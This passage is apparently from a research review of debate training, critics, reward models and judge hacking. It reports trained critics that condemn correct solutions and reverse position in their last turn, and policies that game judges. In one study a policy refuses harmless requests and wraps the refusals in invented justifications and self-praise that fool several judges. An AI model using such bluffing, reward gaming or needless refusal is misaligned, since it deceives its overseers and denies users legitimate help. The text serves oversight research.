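Before training, Wells and colleagues ran debates with the untrained model and adjusted the prompts so that the proposer's reward correlated well with the correctness of its answer. Their training runs are therefore a small test of whether good judging before training carries over into training.

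With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose under all four rewards, and both debate rewards ended with accuracy between that of consultancy and RLVR. When Wells and colleagues then used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the four accuracy curves were close together. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add. This fits what Elasky and colleagues found, that a critic helps only if it classifies solutions better than the judge does alone.

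In the long debate with the Llama judge, judging accuracy fell steeply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Eventually, a correct solution was more likely to lose than to win. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

The transcripts show that the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by complaining that a correct answer fell short of a complete proof. In the long debate, it also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then declare the solution wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Llama judge usually sided with the critic.

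Wells and colleagues blame the failure on two features of the game. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, and it always speaks last. They suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or whether subtler failures would replace this one.

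These results are weak evidence, partly because each curve comes from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues estimate that a 100-step run costs about $250, so repeating four configurations three times would cost about $3,000. They put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and they say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result. The debaters' instructions also included a note about seeking the truth, and Wells and colleagues haven't isolated its effect. They don't claim to have shown that debate is the better method.

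They also didn't run a debate with a frozen critic, which could not have learned the late reversal. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N results suggest that such a critic might have improved the answers just as much without the hacking, though DeepMind's preliminary runs with frozen critics suggest otherwise.

### How a hacked judge can still teach

A judge that wrongly rejects most correct answers can still provide a useful training signal as long as correct answers score higher than wrong ones, because the training algorithm compares answers to the same question.

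Wells and colleagues ran eight debates at a time on each problem and subtracted the group's average proposer reward from each proposer's reward. Suppose five of the eight solutions are correct, but the critic persuades the judge to reject every solution except one correct one. The judge is right about four of the eight solutions, no better than chance. The average reward is 1/8, so the accepted solution gets +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. The five correct solutions get +0.375 in total and the three wrong ones get −0.375, so the update favours correct answers.

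The judge in this example still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is the condition for progress in Rad and colleagues' model. Its harshness therefore slows learning but doesn't reverse it. The proposer learns nothing only on problems where the judge rejects all eight solutions.

Nobody has tested this explanation on these runs. Wells and colleagues observe only that the proposer still seems to have an incentive to give its best answer, even when the judge will probably reject it. Alternatively, much of the improvement may have had little to do with mathematics. The researchers capped each piece of text, including the private reasoning before a solution, at 768 tokens (a few hundred words). A policy that learns to finish within the cap will get more answers right, and even a poor judge can probably tell when a solution stops halfway.

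A direct test of the ranking explanation would compare how often the judge accepted correct and wrong solutions to the same problem at each stage of training. The eight debates per problem already provide the data. If the gap between the two rates vanished in the long debate while accuracy kept rising, the explanation would be wrong.

### When the judge errs the other way

In the DeepMind baseline, where the policy trained against the judge without a critic, the reward rose and accuracy fell. In the long debate of Wells and colleagues, the critic hacked the judge, the proposer won less often and accuracy rose. The results differ because the DeepMind policy learned to get wrong answers accepted, while the critic in the Wells debate learned to get correct answers rejected.

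Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the first kind of error. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and that training raises the share of answers it accepts. Correctness falls whenever the fraction of accepted answers that are correct shrinks by a larger factor than the accepted group grows. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers at first, 10% of them wrong, and later accepts 70%, 30% of them wrong. The reward has risen by ten points, while the share of all answers that are correct has fallen from 54% to 49%.

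Their equation for the ratio of accepted wrong answers to correct ones has two terms. The first is never negative and grows as wrong answers make up more of the accepted answers, so hacking can feed on itself. The second depends on what the policy learns when it moves away from rejected answers. That change speeds up the hacking if it also makes accepted wrong answers more likely relative to correct ones, and it can reverse the trend if it favours correct answers strongly enough.

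Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record, even one that includes every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Detecting it requires more information about the truth. They propose auditing some accepted answers against the truth and using the results to correct training. In their test with a language model, correctness fell while reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall.

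Those audits would not catch the critic that Wells and colleagues trained. They cover only accepted answers, on the assumption that the checker never rejects a correct one, but this critic gets correct answers rejected. A developer who trains with debate would have to audit rejected answers too.

### Why the two experiments disagree about judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate reduces reward hacking, and they say that Wells and colleagues found better accuracy but worsening hacking. The experiments differ in many ways.

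| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Weaker judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, mostly within the policy's reach | Harder contest problems, with room to improve |
| Critic's private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | Any length |
| Critic's visible text | At most 768 tokens per turn | 50 to 150 words |
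| Last speaker in the longest debate | Critic | Proposer |
| Judge under training | Came to reject most correct answers in the long debate | Stable for much longer than without a critic |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems and the models. They argue that Qwen3-30B had already nearly mastered MATH, both at solving the problems and at judging solutions, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues held the policy back with a short reasoning budget. Kenton and colleagues' own policy was more capable, but it faced harder problems and still had to learn both to solve them and to criticize solutions. They also updated all of the model's weights.

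The saturation argument fits the critic's incentives. If the proposer is right nine times out of ten, the critic has a real mistake to point out in one debate out of ten and can win the other nine only by bluffing. On the DeepMind problems, about a third of the policy's first solutions were wrong, so the critic had real errors to find more often. But saturation can't be the full explanation, because the DeepMind critic also stopped conceding and began raising objections to correct solutions.

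Saturation also exaggerates the judge's decline in one measure. Wells and colleagues plotted plain accuracy, which a harsh judge lowers more when most solutions are correct. They also plotted the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected, which doesn't have this problem, and that share rose too.

Judge strength and debater strength may have different effects. Both groups' results suggest that a stronger judge is harder to exploit. The hacking was slower with the Qwen judge than with the Llama one, and in the DeepMind runs a weakened judge accepted invented quotations that the standard judge would probably have checked. Neither group varied the strength of the debaters while holding the judge fixed, so their runs give no evidence that stronger debaters make debate more honest, and a more capable critic might also be better at bluffing.

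The word limit has the best support, because Kenton and colleagues ran debates with and without it. The other experiment capped turns at about 500 words, several times the DeepMind limit, and the critic in the long debate got two turns.

The order of speaking probably matters too. In DeepMind's longer debates, the proposer got the last word, and the weakened judge held up better. In the longer debates run by Wells and colleagues, the critic got another turn and used it for the reversal. The two results may not conflict on whether extra rounds protect the judge, because the groups added different rounds. Running both orders with the same models would take little extra work, but neither group has done it.

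The disagreement is also smaller than the headlines suggest, since both critics hacked the judge when they had no tight word limit. It is unclear why the policy's accuracy collapsed at DeepMind but kept rising in the Qwen runs. The DeepMind critic may have won so completely that correct answers no longer earned more than wrong ones. Another possible reason is that the Qwen runs were short and only part of them took place after the judge began to fail, so accuracy might have collapsed in a longer run too.

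It isn't clear how much a theory of noisy rewards can help here. Rad and colleagues' model gives fairly reassuring results for a noisy judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), however, reports that learning through debate is brittle, so an unreliable judge can reduce accuracy disproportionately. The two use different models of learning, and experiments so far don't show which is closer to practice.

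The November paper also shows that making the debaters opponents can be worse for learning than having them cooperate. The spurious critiques are a fair example of the harm opposition can do. But two trained models that cooperate could win over the judge simply by agreeing, as they could in the protocol of Jiang and colleagues. In an October survey of this work, Carro and colleagues called debate training promising and listed judge exploitation as an unsolved problem.

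### A prover-estimator debate that never got going

Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate, which theorists proposed for arguments too large to check. They report that it consistently failed, and attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through gradient-based training. If they are right, this is a serious objection to the protocol, because all its guarantees concern equilibrium play.

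Each debate starts from the claim that a particular answer to a QuALITY question about a long passage is correct. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, the estimator gives each a probability, and the prover chooses one to split further. When a subclaim is simple enough, a stronger commercial model (gpt-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash) checks it several times, and the majority verdict counts. The prover and the estimator both began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and then trained separately.

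Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim in each. After every iteration, the estimator trained to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth as judged by the stronger model. After every fifth iteration, the prover trained with GRPO. It was rewarded for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct final answers. A KL penalty discouraged it from drifting from the starting model.

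Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. An estimator that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, and one that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence gets 0.24, which is barely better. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, with a few positive spikes. Its KL divergence from the starting model was almost flat, and Guan and Hou think a frozen prover would have behaved about the same.

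When the experiment was repeated with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the estimator's Brier score still swung widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run needed 200 gigabytes of GPU memory and four days for 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't support their claim that the failure is structural rather than a result of scale or of how they implemented the protocol. Their prover updates on every fifth iteration, so it gets at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and the penalty on drift limits each one. The Qwen experiment made about 100 updates, each using 512 debates. The KL divergence of Guan and Hou's prover also stays flat, which means it has hardly adopted any new strategy, although the abstract describes agents that converge on degenerate strategies and exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

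The models also seem unable to play the game at all. In a sample debate after training with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's first subclaim didn't represent the claim it came from, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator answered close to 50% at every level, even though it had the whole passage. Guan and Hou found that the reward from checking such subclaims tracked correctness only weakly. The judge was far stronger than the players, so the usual worry about a weak judge being hacked doesn't apply here.

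The paper's list of limitations supports the same conclusion. It includes the small size of the models, the shallow debates and the lack of any test with deliberately hidden flaws, which the protocol is designed to handle. The paper also states that its results shouldn't count as a refutation of the theory. They support a much narrower finding, that prover-estimator debate doesn't teach very small models, trained briefly, to break down arguments or estimate probabilities.

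The finding bears on the gap between equilibrium and training because the theory assumes an estimator that is well calibrated or can become so. Guan and Hou followed Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator more often than the prover, using five estimator updates for each prover update. This didn't help, because the estimator couldn't learn the task. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers another debate protocol in the same line of work, but a new protocol won't help a debater that can't follow a long passage.

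A fairer test would start with players that can already perform their roles, roughly as Guan and Hou propose. They would first make sure the stronger model's verdicts are consistent, then collect coherent breakdowns of claims from prompted models, train the estimator alone until it is calibrated, and only then train both players together. If training then changed the prover substantially and false claims still won, it would be reasonable to suspect the protocol itself.

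The paper's methods section describes two trained baselines, a single model that answers directly and an older form of debate with a challenger, but the results include no figures for either and no final-answer accuracy for the debate-trained models. A direct-answer run with rewards for correct answers would show whether a model this small could learn to answer these questions under any reward. If it couldn't, the failure of the debate training would not be evidence about prover-estimator debate.

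## Judge accuracy and training results outside debate

Only a few groups have trained models with debate, but developers have used reward models and language-model judges for years. Several studies have measured both the accuracy of these judges and the quality of the policies they train. In most of these studies, the judge reads the policy's answer with no critic, as in DeepMind's protocol A.

### Rising reward and falling quality

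In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments, the small proxy model's score kept rising as the policy trained, while the score from the large model that stood in for the truth rose and then fell. The large model's score peaked higher when the proxy was larger.

Their curve for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), peaks at a distance from the starting policy of

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and returns to its starting level at e, or about 2.7, times that distance. KL divergence is the square of d, so a policy whose divergence is about seven times that of the best stopping point has lost everything it gained.

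### Lower agreement, higher-scoring policy

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a modern version of this experiment at Meta. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which scored replies to users' requests from 0 to 9. They finetuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. They learned to do this from the gold standard's own reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning on its scores. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

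Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold standard on 738 examples, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and zero is chance. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored slightly higher (87.8) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (85.9). In training, every policy earned close to the maximum reward from its own judge, but the policies' gold-standard scores differed greatly.

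| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold standard's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Same failure |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 85.1 | Same failure |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Same failure |
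| 8B, medium reasoning effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than full |
| 8B, low reasoning effort | 79.9 | Severe hacking |

No agreement cutoff separates the judges that failed from the ones that didn't, because the judge with the highest agreement failed. Agreement was also within 0.1 points for the 4B judge that had learned from the gold standard's reasoning and the 8B judge that hadn't, but only the policies trained with the 4B judge kept improving.

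Agreement predicted training results better among judges of the same kind. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the hacking and led to higher peaks, and judges that reasoned for longer trained better policies. This fits the weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that equally accurate proxies hold up equally well. But oversight protocols use different kinds of judging, and agreement was the worst predictor across kinds.

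### What the high score was worth

Liu and colleagues then read the replies of the Llama policy that the 4B reasoning judge had trained. It had largely stopped doing what users asked. It declined harmless requests and surrounded the refusal with text aimed at the judge, including made-up justifications and praise for its own reply. All 100 replies they inspected used this strategy. The policy probably learned it somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, when the gold standard's scores went from rising slowly to rising much faster.

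Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold standard's instructions to warn it about this behaviour, but it still gave the replies high scores. The replies also deceived GPT-4.1, which compares replies in the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put this 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. On the harder prompts, it won only 39% of the time. A policy trained against a judge of paired replies did well on both parts, also by deceptive means.

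The experiment is therefore good evidence that agreement doesn't predict how a policy will score, but poor evidence that the 4B judge trained a better policy. The policy trained with the 14B judge learned to fool that judge, while the policy trained with the 4B judge learned to fool its own judge as well as the gold standard and GPT-4.1. A judge that copies a stronger model's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, and then the stronger model can't detect when a policy exploits them.

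That matters for debate experiments on tasks without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues proposed using a stronger model to score these experiments instead, but a policy could fool that model and the judge in the same way. A critic might help because it could easily attack a reply that ignores the request. The DeepMind policy stopped impersonating the judge once it faced a critic, although it was also learning more slowly.

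### The opposite ranking in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar comparison on short stories and got the opposite result. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained on Reddit votes. Reasoning judges agreed with it more often than answer-only judges at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with answer-only judges scored higher on the gold standard.

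With a 4B judge and a 4B policy, the policy's Elo rating peaked at 961 under the answer-only judge and at 803 under the reasoning judge. By step 460, the policy under the reasoning judge had dropped to 501, while the policy under an untrained reasoning judge was at 542. The trained reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 83.2% of pairs, and the untrained one on 60.0%. This 23-point lead in accuracy gave the policy a higher peak but no advantage by the end of the run. Raychev and colleagues also found that reasoning judges from partway through their own training could train better policies than the more accurate final versions.

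The results of Raychev and colleagues conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only on whether the verdict was right, because their gold standard gives verdicts without reasons. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained this way also failed. The gold standard in the story experiment was also an answer-only model from the same family as the answer-only judges, which may have favoured those judges. A follow-up with a different gold standard was inconclusive. Neither experiment supports a general rule about reasoning, but in both, the static ranking failed to predict which judges worked better in training.

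*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) avoids the doubt about the gold standard by using problems with known answers. It reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points in accuracy when rewarded using the true labels and stayed flat when rewarded by a judge. In 33 of 42 runs, hacking began before the ten-step stretch in which the policy's training answers were most accurate. A policy can thus begin to exploit a judge while still learning from it, as Wells and colleagues' debate runs also suggested.

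### Correlations across many reward models

Some researchers score many reward models on a benchmark, use each one to improve a policy, and correlate the benchmark scores with the policies' performance, rather than comparing two judges.

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward | Correlation between accuracy and policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Preference training on one batch of replies | 0.77 |
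| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Weak |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had the most direct measure of quality. The study used nine reward models to choose preferred replies to the same 8,000 prompts, and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's choices. It then collected 12,190 votes on the nine resulting policies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous replies. The reward models' accuracy at predicting people's preferences was the best predictor of how well the policies did in these votes. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the policies' results. Four of the nine policies did slightly worse than the original Llama model, including the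 one trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that training exploits whatever a reward model is worst at, as the reweighting argument also implies. But they trained their policies on replies that the starting model had written, which gave the policies little chance to find the reward model's weaknesses.

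*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' accuracy at picking the one good reply out of four with their results in both best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning. Accuracy predicted the best-of-16 results very well. In reinforcement learning, low accuracy identified the poor reward models, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models trained poor policies, and these had either started from a different base model than the policy or learned from a different set of prompts.

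Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N selection results well and reinforcement learning results badly, so selection results can't be a very good guide to training. The reinforcement learning sample is much smaller, however, and the mismatched base models account for much of the scatter.

The effect of the base model is the opposite of what Goel and colleagues found, which is that students learn less from labellers that resemble them. The two studies measured different things. Debate experiments usually use a judge and debaters from the same model family, so it would help to know which effect is stronger in that setting.

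### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Both judges write out their reasons before choosing a reply, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests of mathematics, code, instruction-following and general requests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

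The researchers traced the difference to the judges' reasons for their verdicts. When a user says their presentation went badly, for example, a judge might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts learns to use bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

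Across the seven judges, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which counts a verdict only if the reason is also right, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Accuracy therefore ranked those six fairly well but did not predict the collapse with RRM-32B. Six judges is also a very small sample, and Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

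In mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that a judge can be right about the answer but wrong about the reasoning. Debate researchers could adopt the stricter score used there.

Benchmarks that resemble the training conditions seem to predict training results better than general ones. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to train worse policies, and this accuracy was much less predictive than other measures of accuracy. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models that preferred substance to style on the benchmark's hardest pairs trained policies that relied less on style.

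### Changing the protocol and keeping the judge

Oversight research compares protocols for the same judge, but most of the studies above compare different judges. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, come closer to the oversight question. They kept the judge and the policy fixed, changed how the judge delivered its verdict, and measured both the judge's accuracy and the trained policy's performance. Small policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters answered medical and scientific questions, and the judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. The judge's accuracy was its agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models.

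One experiment compared having the judge mark each criterion true or false with having it rate each criterion from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings but trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Across the two judges tested, ratings trained the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons but had no consistent advantage in accuracy.

The likely reason is ties: a judge may label two answers to one question "true" even though one deserves a 9 and the other a 6, and the policy then learns nothing from the pair. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. This is an actual case of a more accurate judge being worse at ranking answers to one question. The effect is modest, though, since in 11 of the 16 comparisons the gap between the policies was no larger than the spread between repeated runs.

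Judge accuracy matched training results more closely when Zhang and colleagues varied the order of the judge's output. Judges that gave a verdict before a critique were the most accurate in five of eight settings, and they trained the best policy in 12 of 16, including ties. The advantage was largest with the weaker, 3-billion-parameter judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the critique comes first, a weak judge writes a mistaken one and then follows it. A debate judge also reads a critic's argument before giving its verdict, so debate might mislead the weakest judges in the same way.

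### How judges age

A fixed judge faces new kinds of answers as the policy improves. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the judge's accuracy, without training a policy against the judge. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers by older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems. Then they tested the judges on answers by newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

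All nine judges were less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on newer answers improved every judge, by up to 7.6 points. In eight of nine cases, judges trained on the newer answers also did worse on the older ones, so harder material isn't the whole explanation. Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers recovered most of the loss for two of the three models tested.

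The judges had more trouble with new questions than with new answers. In 17 of 18 tests, they were less accurate on questions they hadn't trained on, by up to 10 points. This is a problem for Radhakrishnan's plan to freeze a trained judge and use it for debates on a new task.

The losses would probably be larger in reinforcement learning, because these newer models were only better at mathematics and had not been rewarded for getting past the judges. But Singh and colleagues show that the results of a judging experiment on one generation of answers go out of date even without hacking.

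### Judges that train alongside the policy

If a fixed judge goes out of date, one remedy is to keep training it, as prover-verifier games do. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a prover to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way a smaller verifier could check. In some rounds the prover played a sneaky role and tried to get wrong answers accepted. The verifier trained on the true labels, so it learned to reject the tricks the sneaky prover had found.

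In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the verifier became harder to fool and the prover became more accurate, but the prover reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained on correctness alone. They call this difference a legibility tax. Judging accuracy doesn't measure this loss, because a verifier can be very accurate on the solutions the prover writes even if the prover no longer solves problems whose solutions are hard to explain.

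Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate solving a problem from making the solution checkable. A solver first trains on the answer key. A translator then rewrites the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them, and it loses reward if it changes the answer. In each round, the verifier retrains on convincing solutions, both right and wrong, from the current and earlier rounds. By the second round, the "sneaky" translator, which searches for convincing wrong solutions, needed more training steps to find one.

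The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's originals and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's reconstruction of the 2024 game. The comparison provides little evidence about the verifier as a source of reward, because all of the mathematical skill came from the answer key. Kim and Lee also point out that the older game may have scored lower because its prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the new solutions easier to check.

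*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) puts debate and prover-verifier games into one framework and trains several protocols on a toy graph problem and on checking code. A verifier exchanges messages with one or more provers, then decides whether, for example, a program meets its specification. In theory, one prover that answers questions over many rounds can convince a verifier of as much as two debaters can, and two provers that can't see each other's messages can convince it of more. The framework defines success as the verifier deciding correctly, so the experiments measure judging accuracy after training rather than the quality of a policy's own answers.

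Hammond and Adam-Day define a verifier's loss as either its average error or its worst-case error, and their theory suggests that worst-case error is the better one to measure before training. In their protocol, the verifier commits to a strategy that minimizes the sum of its worst error on valid inputs and its worst error on invalid ones, and the prover responds by trying to get every input accepted. They prove that reliable proof systems correspond to approximate equilibria of this game. In the older one-message game, equilibria and reliable proof systems don't have to coincide.

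In the earlier worked example, protocol X's worst errors are 0.10 on correct answers and 0.95 on wrong ones, for a worst-case loss of 1.05. Protocol Y's are 0.20 and 0.25, for a loss of 0.45. The worst-case loss therefore ranks Y first, which matches the order that heavy training produces. The worst case is hard to find, though. It may be too rare to appear in a sample of the current policy's answers, so the experimenter has to search for it, and reinforcement learning is itself such a search.

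### A critic with a judge it can't fool

In *RLAC* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained a critic together with the policy and replaced the fallible judge with an outside check. The policy writes a short biography, and the critic names one claim in it that is likely to be wrong. A program checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic earns the reward if the claim is wrong, and the policy earns it otherwise.

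Wu and colleagues' method raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89% when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies. Training with a fixed reward model reached 72% on the same task, and on four-sentence biographies it lowered the share from 70% to 65%. Checking every fact reached 87% on the longer biographies but took 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for their method. They also report that a critic that keeps learning works better than a fixed one, which supports the limited evidence from DeepMind's preliminary debate runs.

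Unlike the critics in the debate runs, this critic gets no reward for an objection that fails the check, so it has no incentive to bluff. The comparison suggests that an opposing critic can provide a good training signal when the judge's final step is reliable, and that much of the trouble in debate training starts at that step. It also suggests asking a debate critic for one specific claim that the judge can check, though most tasks that need a judge have no reference source like Wikipedia to check it against.

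### How far the results carry over to debate

A critic might respond when the policy finds a weakness in the judge, which a judge alone can't do, so the hacking that Liu and colleagues saw won't necessarily occur in debate. But the static test should be an even weaker guide to training in debate than with a reward model, because the critic's arguments change during training as well as the policy's answers.

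Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. But reward models almost 19 points apart on RewardBench 2 trained equally good policies, and a 23-point lead didn't last in the story-writing runs. Although the comparison is rough because these measures aren't on the same scale, none of the reward-model results suggest that a ten-point gain is enough to determine which protocol trains better.

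The debate experiments have one advantage: their mathematics problems have known answers. A policy can't deceive an answer key the way Liu and colleagues' policy deceived gpt-oss-120b, so a gain measured against the key is real. Zhang and colleagues' design would transfer easily to these tasks. An experimenter could use the same judge and starting policy for consultancy, short debate and long debate, and record the judge's accuracy, the share of tied rewards and the policy's final accuracy under each protocol.
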